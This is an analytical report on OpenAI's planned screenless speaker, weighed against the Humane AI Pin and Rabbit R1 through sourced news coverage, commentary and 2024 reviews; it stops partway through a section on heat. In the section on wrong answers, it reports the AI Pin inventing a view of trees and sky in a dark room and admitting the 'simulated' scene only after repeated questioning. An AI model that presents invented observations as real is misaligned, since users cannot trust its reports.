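# OpenAI's planned screenless device compared with the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

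## The three devices and how the comparison arose

OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is developing a consumer device with Jony Ive, the designer behind the look of the iPhone. The device has no display, and its owner will mostly talk to it and hear spoken replies. In January 2026 a senior OpenAI executive said the company was on track to unveil it in the second half of the year. Commentators immediately compared it with two earlier gadgets built around an AI assistant: the AI Pin, from the San Francisco start-up Humane, and the R1, from the Californian start-up Rabbit. Both gadgets reached buyers in April 2024 and promised to take over some of what people do on their phones. Reviewers panned them, and within a year the AI Pin no longer worked.

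The comparison implies that because the Humane AI Pin and the Rabbit R1 failed, OpenAI's device probably will too. The strength of that argument depends on how similar the three devices are. This is hard to judge because OpenAI has said little on the record about its device, and the design reporters describe has changed since commentators first made the comparison. In January 2026 people expected something to wear or carry in a pocket, but since February reporters have described a speaker for the home.

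### What each product is

Former Apple employees Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno founded Humane, which announced the AI Pin in November 2023 and began shipping it in April 2024. It cost $699, plus $24 a month for a phone number, mobile data and the AI service. The pin was a small metal-framed computer that attached magnetically to the outside of a shirt, with a second battery on the inside. The front had a touchpad, a camera and a small laser projector. The wearer pressed the touchpad and spoke, and the pin sent the request over the mobile network to AI models on remote servers, then spoke the answer. Humane marketed it as a way to make calls, send messages, take photographs, translate conversations and look things up without taking out a phone. HP bought most of Humane's assets in February 2025, and the pins stopped working at the end of that month.

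Rabbit's founder, Jesse Lyu, showed the R1 at the CES trade fair in Las Vegas in January 2024, and deliveries began that spring at $199 with no subscription. The R1 is a bright orange handheld, about half the size of a phone, which Rabbit designed with the Swedish firm Teenage Engineering. It has a 2.88-inch touchscreen, a scroll wheel, a swivelling camera, and a button that the user holds down to speak. It connects to the internet over Wi-Fi or through a SIM card that the owner supplies. Rabbit promised more than Humane did. It said that its "large action model", a system that would operate apps and websites as a person does, would order a taxi or a meal for the user. The R1 outlasted the AI Pin, and Rabbit kept releasing software for it, including a redesigned operating system, rabbitOS 2, in September 2025.

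OpenAI's device has no public name, and almost everything known about its build comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is Bloomberg's from July 2026, relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker* (2026). Bloomberg's sources described a rechargeable speaker that its owner can carry from room to room, with a camera and other sensors that take in the surroundings, and mechanical parts that move by themselves to make it seem alive. It would control household appliances, play media, answer questions and respond to messages. It would also draw on its owner's emails and other personal information, and offer help unprompted. It would hold conversations using an advanced version of GPT-Live, a voice mode that OpenAI released in July 2026. GPT-Live is full-duplex, meaning it can listen and speak at the same time. Bloomberg added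 the shape and price in August. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026), the speaker is a metal doughnut the size of a hockey puck, with lights that come on while it listens and parts that move while it responds, and it will cost between $300 and $400.

The AI Pin and the R1 were voice-first, meaning that speech was the main way to use them. People often remember them as working by voice alone, but both also had visual displays and manual controls. The AI Pin projected text and simple menus in green light onto the wearer's palm, and the wearer navigated them by tilting the hand and pinching the fingers. The R1 had a small, ordinary screen that showed answers as text and pictures from the start. At launch, touch input worked mostly for an on-screen keyboard, and users controlled most other functions with the wheel.

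| | AI Pin | R1 | OpenAI's device, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of use | On clothing | In the hand | Around the home |
| Ways to give it information | Speech, touchpad, hand gestures, camera | Speech, scroll wheel, on-screen keyboard, camera | Speech, camera, other sensors |
| Ways it answers | Speech, text on the palm | Speech, text and pictures on a screen | Speech, lights, moving parts |
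| Price | $699 plus $24 a month | $199 | $300 to $400 |
| First deliveries | April 2024 | Spring 2024 | After February 2027 |

So the failures of 2024 are not strictly evidence about devices that only talk. OpenAI's device would be a more direct test of whether such a device can work than either predecessor. A light can indicate that the speaker is listening, and a moving part that it is answering, but neither can show a map or a list of search results. A companion phone app could show these, but it would send people back to the screen they were supposed to avoid.

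### From io to a speaker

OpenAI's hardware effort became public in May 2025, when the company announced that it was buying io Products, a start-up that Jony Ive and other former Apple executives had founded the year before. Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026) puts the price at about $6.5 billion, while Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* gives $6.4 billion. Tang Tan, a co-founder of io who had run product design for the iPhone and the Apple Watch, became OpenAI's chief hardware officer. Ive did not join the staff, and his studio, LoveFrom, remains a separate firm that supplies designs for OpenAI's engineers to turn into products. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* reports that Ive has the final word on nearly every design choice and that some of the engineers have complained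 that LoveFrom is secretive and slow to revise its work.

The first hard facts about the device came from a trademark lawsuit. iyO, a start-up that makes audio devices, sued OpenAI soon after the purchase because "io" and "iyO" sound the same. In a 2025 declaration to the court, Tan stated that the device was neither an in-ear product nor a wearable. His statement deserves more weight than a remark on a stage because a false sworn statement can bring penalties. Rumours of OpenAI earbuds code-named Sweetpea still circulated in January 2026, according to TechSpot. They are compatible with Tan's statement, which covered the device at issue in the case and not everything OpenAI might one day make.

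Ive and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the project publicly in November 2025 and confirmed that they had working prototypes. They mostly described how the device would feel to use, without explaining what it would do. They said it would be "peaceful", an "active participant" that did not annoy people and, in Altman's words, "simple, beautiful, and playful".

A statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set off the comparison. He spoke on 19 January 2026 at an event held by the news site Axios in Davos during the World Economic Forum. Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year. He would not commit to putting it on sale in 2026. He called the latter part of the year the "most likely" time and added that "we will see how things advance".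 He also would not say whether the device was a pin, an earpiece or something else.

With the device's form left open, the AI Pin was an obvious precedent. It too had come from former Apple people who wanted to free their customers from the phone, and people in the industry remembered how it had ended. Axios made the connection in the same article, calling early AI gadgets such as the AI Pin "largely flops" while noting that many companies were about to try again. A few weeks later, a reader commenting on a MacRumors story predicted that OpenAI's product would be "the Humane AI Pin 2.0". But OpenAI had already told a judge, in Tan's declaration months earlier, that its first device would not be a pin.

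In February, OpenAI told the court in another filing in the iyO case that its first hardware device would not ship to customers before the end of February 2027, that it had made no packaging or marketing material, and that it would not use the name "io" for its AI hardware. The headline of MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026) calls this a delay, which it was relative to OpenAI's original aim of shipping before the end of 2026. The new date did not contradict Lehane, who had spoken only of an unveiling. Technology companies often show a product months before they sell it, and Humane delivered the AI Pin five months after announcing it. The filing gives only the earliest shipping date, so the device could ship well after February 2027.

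That same month the technology publication The Information reported that the first product would be a speaker with a camera, priced at $200 to $300 and launching in February 2027 at the earliest. According to MacRumors' summary of the report, the speaker would recognise faces much as Apple's Face ID does and let people make purchases. OpenAI staff heard in an internal presentation that it would watch its users and nudge them towards their goals, for instance by suggesting an early night before a morning meeting. A lamp and a pair of smart glasses would follow in 2028 or later, though OpenAI might still cancel them.

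Bloomberg's July report confirmed the speaker and the camera. Its sources said people inside OpenAI call the product a first-of-its-kind computer built for AI rather than a speaker, and want it to behave like a companion with a personality. OpenAI was aiming to unveil it in 2026 and release it in 2027. An OpenAI spokesperson declined to comment.

Some of these reports are better supported than others. Two newsrooms have separately described a speaker with a camera for release in 2027, so that much is reasonably solid. Only Bloomberg has reported the moving parts and the doughnut shape. The Information put the price at $200 to $300, and Bloomberg later put it above $300. Costs may have risen, OpenAI may not have decided on a price, or one set of sources may have been better informed. No independent check appeared over the summer, and MacRumors' July roundup, *OpenAI's First Devices*, still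 gave the older range. OpenAI has publicly confirmed a device that is neither in-ear nor wearable and will not ship before March 2027. In an October 2026 court filing, it added only that it was working on "a new family of devices designed for the AI era". In the middle of that month, eleven weeks before the end of the half-year Lehane had named, Bloomberg was still describing the product from its own earlier reporting.

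The change of form affects the comparison with the AI Pin and the R1. A speaker that stays at home does not have to be light enough to wear on a shirt, last a day away from a charger or work over a mobile network, and its owner does not have to talk to it in front of strangers. But it must compete with the speakers and phones already in the house. Only some of the criticisms of the older products therefore apply to OpenAI's, and the record of home speakers has become relevant since January.

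### Which device is the first

OpenAI has already shipped hardware. In July 2026, a day after Bloomberg's report on the speaker, customers began to receive Codex Micro, a miniature keypad for programmers who use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. OpenAI built it with Work Louder, a small keyboard maker, and TechSpot gives its price as $230. Because it is an accessory for people who already use one OpenAI product, its reception gives almost no indication of whether households want a talking computer. The Next Web therefore calls the speaker the first *consumer* product to come out of io.

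OpenAI also plans devices other than the speaker. Bloomberg counted about five products in development and reported that OpenAI had explored a pendant, which would be much closer to Humane's idea, and that it eventually wants to build a mobile device that can replace the smartphone. In April 2026 the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo predicted something more conventional, an OpenAI phone organised around an AI agent (software that carries out tasks in several steps) instead of separate apps. Kuo reasoned that only a phone captures its user's location, activity and communication as they happen. According to MacRumors, he first put mass production in 2028 and then moved it to the first half of 2027, with combined shipments of around 30 million units over 2027 and 2028 if development stays on schedule. If his forecast is right, the phone could be in mass production within months of the speaker's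 release. "Screenless" would then describe OpenAI's first consumer product and not its view of computing in general. Humane and Rabbit had no second product to fall back on when their first one disappointed.

### Apple's lawsuit

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan and Chang Liu, a former iPhone engineer, in a federal court in California. Apple alleges that Liu exploited a login flaw to download dozens of confidential files after moving to OpenAI, that Tan told job candidates to bring "actual parts" from Apple to their interviews, and that OpenAI misled a supplier into applying one of Apple's secret metal-finishing techniques. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), OpenAI denied having or wanting Apple's secrets and published messages in which Apple staff asked Liu for technical help after he had left. It also asked the court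 to dismiss the case, arguing that Apple had named only broad categories of information and no specific secret, according to Claims Journal's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026). Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that at a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar Apple's former employees at OpenAI from using its proprietary information, but called Apple's proposal for a forensic inspection of all devices holding its secrets a "huge ask". It also reports that OpenAI had filed a counter-accusation hours earlier, alleging that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files about OpenAI's unreleased hardware to personal accounts and had presented its plans to Apple executives. Apple said it had found nothing to support this.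 OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case runs, as Mendes (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*. It also agreed to collect forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026) in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. The trial is to begin on 19 July 2027, according to Sellers (2026) in *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle*.

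That date is nearly five months after the earliest day OpenAI has said it could ship, so the speaker may be on sale before a jury hears the case. In July The Next Web warned that an injunction could keep OpenAI from selling any hardware. The order that Davila discussed in October was narrower. It would forbid the use of Apple's information and would delay the speaker only if the speaker depends on that information, which Apple concedes it cannot establish without access to OpenAI's records. The casing is the part most likely to cause a problem, given the allegation about metal finishing and Bloomberg's description of a high-quality metal body. Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, argues that the suit is already slowing OpenAI's hardware work because Apple engineers have become reluctant to interview there and suppliers have grown wary.

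## What commentators argued in 2026

Lehane's statement in Davos brought the comparison with the AI Pin and the R1 to a wide audience, but a few writers had already made it. In May 2025, a day after OpenAI released its video about buying io, Graham Barlow listed lessons from the two products in TechRadar's *5 mistakes Sam Altman and Jony Ive need to avoid*. On 3 January 2026, sixteen days before Davos, Notebookcheck published Fawad Murtaza's *OpenAI is reportedly developing pen-shaped AI device with microphone and camera*, about a rumoured device code-named Gumdrop. Murtaza put it in the same category as the AI Pin and asked what it could do that an iPhone could not.

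Writers repeated the comparison each time new details of OpenAI's device emerged. Most gave it only a sentence or two, and OpenAI had not yet shown the device they were judging. Some pointed to the failures of the AI Pin and the R1. Others thought the phone leaves no room for such a gadget, however good, while a more hopeful group blamed the failures on poor workmanship. Since July, several have compared the device mainly with other home speakers. These positions conflict because, for example, if Humane and Rabbit simply built bad products, their failures are weak evidence about a good one.

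### Counting the failures

The simplest argument is that gadgets built around an AI assistant have flopped, so OpenAI's probably will too. Axios made this point again soon after its first report from Davos. Its article *OpenAI's "secret" new device is coming. Here's what we know so far* said that AI hardware had "repeatedly failed to break through" and that OpenAI's device might test whether it ever would. The technology columnist Shelly Palmer argued much the same, in a column that wrongly described Humane as still looking for a buyer months after HP had bought most of its assets. In July, Forlini and Herrera (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman and Jony Ive formed a dream team to reinvent hardware* that the R1 and the AI Pin "flopped spectacularly on arrival". They noted that Humane had raised $241 million, so a lack of money is not an obvious explanation for its failure.

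The failures of the AI Pin and the R1 in 2024 are limited evidence about how OpenAI's device will do. Even if half of all AI gadgets succeeded, the first two would both fail a quarter of the time. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb, estimates the chance of success for someone who starts with no opinion by dividing the number of successes plus one by the number of attempts plus two. The estimate is one in two before any attempts and one in four after two failures, so OpenAI's device will probably fail but has a real chance of success. The two failures added little for anyone who was already pessimistic, since someone who had watched eight earlier gadgets fail would only have lowered their estimate from one in ten to one in twelve.

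Even the figure of one in four depends on the two failures being independent, and they were not. Both products reached buyers in April 2024 and relied on the AI models available that spring. If those models were not good enough, both products failed for the same reason, and the two cases provide little more evidence than one would.

The odds also depend on which products are counted, which forecasters call the reference class. The January Axios article that called early AI gadgets "largely flops" also reported that about 10 million AI-equipped glasses were already shipping each year. Cristiano Amon, the chief executive of the chipmaker Qualcomm, expected annual shipments to reach 100 million in 2026 or 2027. Amon sells chips for such products, so his forecast should be treated with caution, but including the glasses makes it hard to say that AI hardware always fails. In February, Tangermann,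 in *OpenAI's Hardware Device Just Leaked, and You Will Cringe*, added other products as warnings, including pendants that listen to everything their wearers say and Amazon's AI-powered version of Alexa, which had not "really moved the needle".

Two cases are also too few to show what went wrong. The first lesson on Barlow's list at TechRadar was that people sometimes need a screen because everyone they deal with is using one. On the day of Lehane's statement, Android Central's *OpenAI's audio-first hardware product could launch this year, and I'm excited* drew the opposite lesson from the same two products. It counted both the AI Pin's projector and the R1's touchscreen as screens, and argued that any device with a screen has to compete with the phone and will lose. It therefore treated OpenAI's plan for an audio device with no display as a reason for confidence. The article mentioned leaks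 about earbuds, so some of this enthusiasm may have been for a product that reporters no longer expect. The AI Pin and the R1 each had a small display and failed, which fits both the view that they had too much screen and the view that they had too little. Telling the two explanations apart would require a similar product with no display or a much better one.

In late September, CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* described new products that included bag charms, digital work badges and a handheld device that Meta had announced that week. Dan Ives, a partner at the investment bank Yorkville Ives, told the broadcaster that "the consumer AI revolution is just beginning", and that with trillions of dollars going into AI, people should expect more gadgets. Spending on that scale explains why companies will make them, but it isn't evidence that anyone will keep using them. If several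 of the new products fail, and for different reasons, the track record will be a much stronger argument than it was in January. The argument would be much weaker if even one gadget built solely around an AI assistant sold in large numbers and was still in daily use a year later.

### What the phone already does

Notebookcheck argued that devices like the AI Pin and the R1 "haven't really taken off" because an ordinary smartphone can do almost everything they can, and consumers know it. Murtaza's question about the iPhone leads to the same argument, which does not depend on how many earlier devices failed. The argument also rests on an unstated assumption that people will not pay for a second device and keep it charged to do what their first one already does.

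Six Colors (2025) had applied this reasoning to io in the month OpenAI bought it. Its columnist thought it unlikely, "just as with the Humane pin", that an AI accessory could offer much beyond what a phone could do with help from earbuds, glasses or a watch. Tangermann made a similar argument after the focus moved from a wearable to a speaker, seeing no clear feature to distinguish the speaker from the phone people already carry, which can run every major chatbot. Esat Dedezade, in Stuff's *Even with iPhone designer Sir Jony Ive behind it, I'm not convinced*, summed up the general verdict on the AI Pin and the R1 as "This could have just been an app." Dedezade conceded that neither device guaranteed the same fate for OpenAI's hardware, but thought they showed how hard it is to make an AI device that deserves a place beside the smartphone when the phone could run the same software.

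In *I already hate OpenAI's 'iPhone killer' device*, John responded to the pen rumour. According to the leak, OpenAI wanted to sell a "third core device" to go with the phone and the laptop. John said he would happily accept a replacement for the iPhone he already spends too much time on, but he did not want another gadget to fill the few hours when he is not looking at a screen.

His complaint and Barlow's advice together imply a dilemma for designers of such products. A device that replaces the phone has to do everything a phone does, including the jobs that need a screen, and Barlow thinks this is where Humane went wrong. The alternative, and the only option for a home speaker with no display, is to supplement the phone by doing something it cannot, or by doing one of its jobs so much better that people will pay for a second device.

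One common reply is that OpenAI needs its own hardware to collect information that Apple will not share. Tony Fadell, known as the father of the iPod, has made this argument most clearly, although he accepts much of the case against these gadgets. According to iClarified, he thinks the phone is still the better way to receive information, and he dismisses the idea that consumers want to carry a second, screenless device. But in remarks that AppleInsider reported in January, he said OpenAI's device would have to capture sound, video and perhaps biometric data because "Apple's not going to give them access on the iPhone." He guessed that it would be glasses or a pen. He was apparently wrong about the form, but the reported speaker does have a camera and other sensors. Murtaza had made a similar suggestion as a joke, that the pen might be a way to "scrape reality" for training data.

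Jitesh Ubrani, who tracks device shipments at the market research firm IDC, said in July in Engadget's *Smart speakers could help OpenAI lose even more money* that AI has to understand the world around its user to be truly helpful. He said a company like OpenAI can achieve that only with hardware.

OpenAI's reasons for wanting to sell a device, such as its difficulties with Apple, do not give customers a reason to buy one. The reply therefore holds only if the extra sensors make the device useful in ways a phone is not.

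New Atlas' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-designed AI device targets home use*, from August, is the best attempt to show that they could. Its author had spent several months building a home assistant, called Yaffle, and had found that the speaker itself was "almost irrelevant". The hard part was context, because an assistant has to know which room its user is in, what the user was talking about thirty seconds earlier, and what "that" refers to in "turn that off". It also has to recognise when two words are enough of an answer. A camera in the room could help with some of this because it would see what a phone in a pocket cannot. The author had no experience of OpenAI's device, so the article describes an opportunity but cannot show that OpenAI has taken it.

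The unstated premise also has exceptions, because people sometimes pay for a device that duplicates their phone if it is more convenient. The writer at Android Central pointed out that AI voice recorders are finding business customers although they offer the same functions as a phone. Any phone can play music and set a timer, yet the big technology companies shipped more than 100 million smart speakers and displays in 2022, according to Engadget. The redundancy argument is therefore too strong as a general rule, and how well it applies to OpenAI's device depends on the task. It would gain support if owners of AI gadgets went back to their phones for tasks that both can do, or if phone makers gave their own assistants the same abilities before OpenAI released its speaker. Evidence that people preferred the gadget for even a few frequent tasks would weaken it.

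### Poor products, or a poor idea

In May 2025, while announcing the sale of io to OpenAI, Ive told Bloomberg that the AI Pin and the R1 "were very poor products," Richard Lawler reported at The Verge. "There has been an absence of new ways of thinking expressed in products," Ive said. If he is right, the 2024 failures were the fault of Humane and Rabbit and don't count against the idea of an AI device. But he was hardly a neutral judge, since OpenAI was buying io for billions of dollars in the expectation that he would do better.

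Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's founder, responded in an email to The Verge. He called Ive his "hero" and said it was an honour to be mentioned, but objected to Rabbit being compared with Humane. According to Mezha's *Jony Ive called Rabbit and Humane bad products*, Lyu said Humane had stopped fighting and had been absorbed and closed down by another company, whereas Rabbit admitted that the R1's launch had been troubled and was still improving the product. Gizmodo's reporter noted that Rabbit had steadily added features and wrote that Ive might be right, "or maybe he'll eat his words".

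Rabbit's continued work on the R1 partly tests Ive's explanation. If poor workmanship were the only problem, the R1 should have recovered as Rabbit repaired it, but commentary from 2026 suggests it has not. Android Central credited Rabbit with overhauling the operating system but still described a device that "never caught on". Dedezade at Stuff called it a heavily discounted curiosity for enthusiasts. A bad launch can ruin a product's reputation for good, and a start-up cannot easily afford a second launch, so the R1's history counts only somewhat against the view that good engineering would have been enough.

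In June 2025, BGR's *OpenAI's First AI Device Won't Succeed On Jony Ive's Name Alone* made a fuller case for optimism. Its writer had originally seen no reason for the AI Pin to exist, but a year later decided that the main issue was that "the technology wasn't there yet". The writer argued that OpenAI would have more capable models and could learn from the companies that failed first, so software would decide the outcome and the device's shape would matter much less. Ive also thought a better product could succeed, but he criticized the 2024 products for a lack of new thinking, whereas on BGR's account Humane could have had a good idea too early.

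In January, Velasco questioned in *OpenAI's Mysterious Hardware Device Finally Has A Launch Timeframe* whether Jony Ive's involvement was reason enough to trust the device. He noted that Ive designed the iMac G4 and the Power Mac G4 Cube, which Apple's followers adore, but also thought Apple's much-criticised butterfly keyboard was a good idea. The Cube is an awkward example of Ive's success, because it sold poorly despite that admiration and Apple dropped it after a year. Velasco also predicted that OpenAI would choose a familiar form to avoid the AI Pin's fate. He had earbuds in mind, but a speaker fits the prediction too.

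Barlow's list at TechRadar can serve as a rough check on whether OpenAI has learned from its predecessors. Besides the advice about screens, which OpenAI has reportedly ignored, Barlow demands a sensible price, conversation without stilted replies or long pauses, no invented facts at all, and some ability to work offline. The expected price is well below what Humane charged but up to twice what Rabbit did. GPT-Live was built for more natural conversation, though nobody outside OpenAI has heard it on this hardware. How much the speaker will be able to do offline is unknown. No language model has met the demand for no invented facts, so if Barlow is right that it is essential, every AI gadget has this problem, not only OpenAI's.

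Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Forlini and Herrera that OpenAI's biggest challenge was "delivering on something that is compelling enough to get people to actually buy it." Sag was not predicting failure, but even a well-made device can fail if it gives people no reason to own it. Ive's criticism of the 2024 products mostly concerns a different problem, how well they were made.

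Lance Ulanoff was harsher on 7 August, in TechRadar's *I asked Gemini and ChatGPT to build OpenAI's mythical AI hardware*. He wrote that a price above $300 was "almost instantly a hard no" for a companion with "no defined purpose" beyond keeping AI close by, when even the "woebegone" R1 costs $199. He also thought OpenAI had missed its moment, because people were excited about generative AI in 2023 and he estimated that half of them now hate or deeply distrust it. That estimate is his impression, not a survey result, though Forlini and Herrera's sources raised similar worries about trust. Ulanoff then had two chatbots draw the device from Bloomberg's description, and admitted that Gemini's picture left him more intrigued. He wrote that he "could be wrong" and that this might be the first AI gadget to break through.

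This is the easiest of the arguments to check against existing evidence, because reviewers wrote down what they disliked in 2024. If they mainly complained about slow answers, overheating and mistakes, and newer chips and models have since fixed those problems, Ive and BGR have a good case. If the same reviewers would have rejected even a fast, accurate AI Pin that did not overheat, because they had no use for it, better engineering will not make OpenAI's device succeed either.

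### From iPhone killer to Alexa rival

Bloomberg's July report changed what many writers compared the device with. The same day, Lewis Wallace wrote in Cult of Mac's *OpenAI's first device sounds more like an Alexa beater* that it sounded like a bigger threat to Apple's HomePod, Amazon's Alexa devices and other smart speakers than to the iPhone. Investors apparently agreed. The Next Web reported that shares in Sonos, which makes home speakers, fell by more than 10% in late trading before recovering some of the loss, while Apple's slipped by less than 1%. Those who sold Sonos shares were in effect betting that OpenAI would win customers, and most columnists were less optimistic.

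Notebookcheck illustrated its January article with a picture of the AI Pin, but in August its article *OpenAI's donut with cameras, speakers, and ChatGPT said to be portable* named the HomePod as the direct competitor. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) mentioned the AI Pin only after discussing Amazon's and Google's AI speakers and ElliQ, which Intuition Robotics has sold since 2022 as a companion for older people. ElliQ looks like a desk lamp, has moving parts, and starts conversations several times a day with a joke or a question. OpenAI's device, as reported, is far more like ElliQ than like the R1.

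The writer at Engadget called OpenAI's planned speaker a "distracting side quest", borrowing a phrase that Fidji Simo, then an OpenAI executive, had used to warn staff about costly projects. The market for smart speakers is shrinking, and Ubrani said that "many people would balk at the idea of spending $300 for a speaker". He added that smarter assistants from Amazon and Google had not changed the market's direction much. But he considered a speaker the easiest way into hardware, because it needs a simpler supply chain than a phone or a pair of glasses and, unlike a phone, does not need certification from mobile networks. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI's first gadget is a $300 doughnut-shaped speaker that moves* also identified the price as the main risk, and quoted TechCrunch's description of "an expensive talking AI donut".

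Ben Lovejoy argued in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI's hardware device may partly compete with AirPods Ultra* that OpenAI's device might also compete with the camera-equipped earbuds he expects from Apple. He granted that a speaker is more convenient at home, where it leaves people's ears free and several people can talk to it. But he could not imagine taking a speaker to a bar, and he expected the earbuds to win easily outside the home.

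The strongest objection to dropping the old comparison is that OpenAI wants the device to be an assistant that knows its owner and volunteers help, not just a speaker. To sell that, OpenAI will need customers who want a dedicated AI assistant, and Humane and Rabbit could not find enough of them. The device would also still compete with phones. Wallace ended his Cult of Mac article by observing that anyone with Apple's improved Siri on an iPhone already has a portable assistant that plays audio, answers questions and controls the home. The headline of TweakTown's *OpenAI's next hardware is a doughnut-shaped smart speaker with moving parts*, published a month later, included the claim that the speaker "wants to be your new phone".

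Which comparison is better depends on how people use the device. If they mostly ask it for music and timers, it is a smart speaker, and Alexa's record is the best guide to its prospects. If they mainly use it to handle messages, plan their days and complete tasks, it will be doing what Humane and Rabbit promised, and their failures in 2024 become relevant again. Nobody can observe this until people own the device, but what OpenAI chooses to demonstrate at the unveiling will be a strong hint.

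## Speed, accuracy, heat and battery life

Reviewers who tested the AI Pin and the R1 in the spring of 2024 complained of long waits, wrong answers and batteries that did not last the day, and they also said the AI Pin got hot. Some of these problems came from software and AI models that companies have since replaced. Better models won't fix the rest, which came from the size of the device, where people wore it or the network it used.

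### One request, stage by stage

Users press the touchpad on the AI Pin or the talk button on the R1 to make a spoken request. The press takes almost no time and marks when the request begins and ends, which a hands-free assistant has to detect on its own.

The device records the question and sends the audio to a server over a mobile network or Wi-Fi. A speech-recognition model turns the audio into text. Other software identifies the type of request, picks a service to handle it and fetches any outside information, in this case a forecast. A language model writes the reply, a speech-synthesis model turns it into speech, and the server sends the speech back to the device, which plays it.

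In a simple chain, each stage waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. A weak signal slows both the upload and the reply. The forecast may come from another company's server, which adds its own delay. Longer answers also take longer to generate.

Errors build up too, because a later stage usually cannot recover what an earlier one lost. If the speech recogniser mishears a name, the language model will write a fluent answer about the wrong person. Six stages that each work 95% of the time produce a good answer 74% of the time. If each works 80% of the time, the figure drops to 26%.

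### Seconds of waiting

Reviewers could time only the full wait between a request and the response. Wong writes in *Humane's Ai Pin Isn't Ready to Replace Your Phone* that the AI Pin could take six seconds to answer a basic question, such as one about the weather, while Alexa, Google Assistant and even Siri answered almost immediately. David Pierce of The Verge tested the pin for nearly two weeks. When he tried to save a note about a library book sale, he got an error message after ten seconds, according to his review, which Siegler quotes in *Most of the time, nothing happens*. Pierce also waited 13 seconds for the pin to identify the Brooklyn Bridge, and it gave him the name of a different bridge, according to TechRadar's *Humane AI Pin review roundup*.

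The R1 was no faster. In Tom's Guide's *Rabbit R1 review*, Mark Spoonauer reported that he asked it how the stock market was doing and waited 11 seconds for an answer. He was on Wi-Fi, so poor mobile coverage cannot explain the delay. It must have come mostly from the R1's software or the servers behind it, and a home speaker with equally slow servers would be just as slow.

These waits are long compared with the gaps in human conversation. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, Stivers and colleagues (2009) used video recordings of natural conversations in ten languages from around the world to measure the gap between a yes-or-no question and its answer. They found a similar pattern in all of them. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, about a fifth of a second, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, and the averages for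 individual languages ranged from 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish.

The figure depends on the sample and the method. English speakers averaged 236 milliseconds in that study. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* also lists English averages of 410 to 480 milliseconds from other work. A newer study of 24 languages found an average of 59 milliseconds, according to *Human turn-taking development*. All of these averages are under half a second. The AI Pin's six seconds was nearly thirty times the ten-language average, and the R1's eleven was more than fifty times.

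That comparison is a little harsh on the gadgets, since most people can answer a yes-or-no question without looking anything up. A person asked about the stock market would also need a few seconds to check, but would say "let me see" straight away. Dua Rashid wrote in Gizmodo's *Rabbit R1 Review* that the R1 gave no such sign after an ordinary spoken question. She would repeat herself, then discover that she had interrupted the device while it was working on her request and would have to start over. The silence therefore made some waits longer than the processing required.

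### Wrong answers

Pierce estimated that for every successful interaction with the AI Pin he had three or four unsuccessful ones, a success rate of 20% to 25%. At least half the time he got no answer. These are one reviewer's impressions, not a controlled test, but others had similar trouble. Their examples show that the language model was only part of the problem.

Wong reported the clearest case of a model inventing things. At 1:29 a.m., with the blinds down, he had the AI Pin describe his living room using its camera, and the description included trees outside the window. When he asked how it could see them, the pin added a white house, an apartment building and a blue sky with wispy clouds. It said that the description came from a "simulated scene analysis" only after he asked more questions.

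Many of the R1's mistakes had more mundane causes. It put the temperature in New Jersey at 30 degrees when it was 83 degrees Fahrenheit. Spoonauer suspected it had switched to Celsius, which would make the answer roughly right, since 83°F is about 28°C. Joe Maring, who lives in Michigan, listed other mistakes in Digital Trends' *The Rabbit R1 is one of the worst gadgets I’ve ever reviewed*. The R1 gave him forecasts for Houston and for a county in Minnesota, and directed him to a coffee shop in Illinois. When he said he was planning a trip to Paris and asked what to see and eat there, it opened the food-delivery service DoorDash. On the day the 2024 NFL draft began, it gave him the dates of the 2022 draft and then, a second later, those of the 2023 draft.

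A stronger language model would probably avoid the DoorDash mistake, because it would understand that the question was about a holiday. It would also be better at noticing that a search result is two years old. But no model can find the nearest coffee shop if the device supplies the wrong location, so that fault needs ordinary software fixes. Rabbit started on these quickly, and by 1 May 2024 it had released an update that improved the R1's use of GPS and let owners set the time zone, after Spoonauer's unit had run three hours slow. Six months and many updates later, Android Authority's *I struggled through a whole day with the Rabbit R1* (2024) still listed "gets things wrong a lot" among its weaknesses.

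Location should be much less of a problem for a home speaker, since the owner can enter an address once, but other errors remained in 2026. That June, Google released a home speaker built for its current Gemini models, using household Wi-Fi and Google's own servers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that critics liked its more natural conversation but found that it tended to ignore some questions and could get confused. That is far better than the AI Pin, which failed most of the time, but it suggests that better models alone do not make a speaker dependable.

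### Heat and the mobile network

Wong's AI Pin overheated at least a dozen times in a little over a week, and each time he had to wait for it to cool down, sometimes for several minutes. Pierce's shut down after more than a couple of minutes of use, even in 40°F (4°C) weather in New York. CNET's Scott Stein found that the pin needed to cool off whenever he used the laser display for more than a few minutes, and Engadget's Cherlynn Low wrote that its chrome edges felt as if they burned her skin, according to ZDNET.

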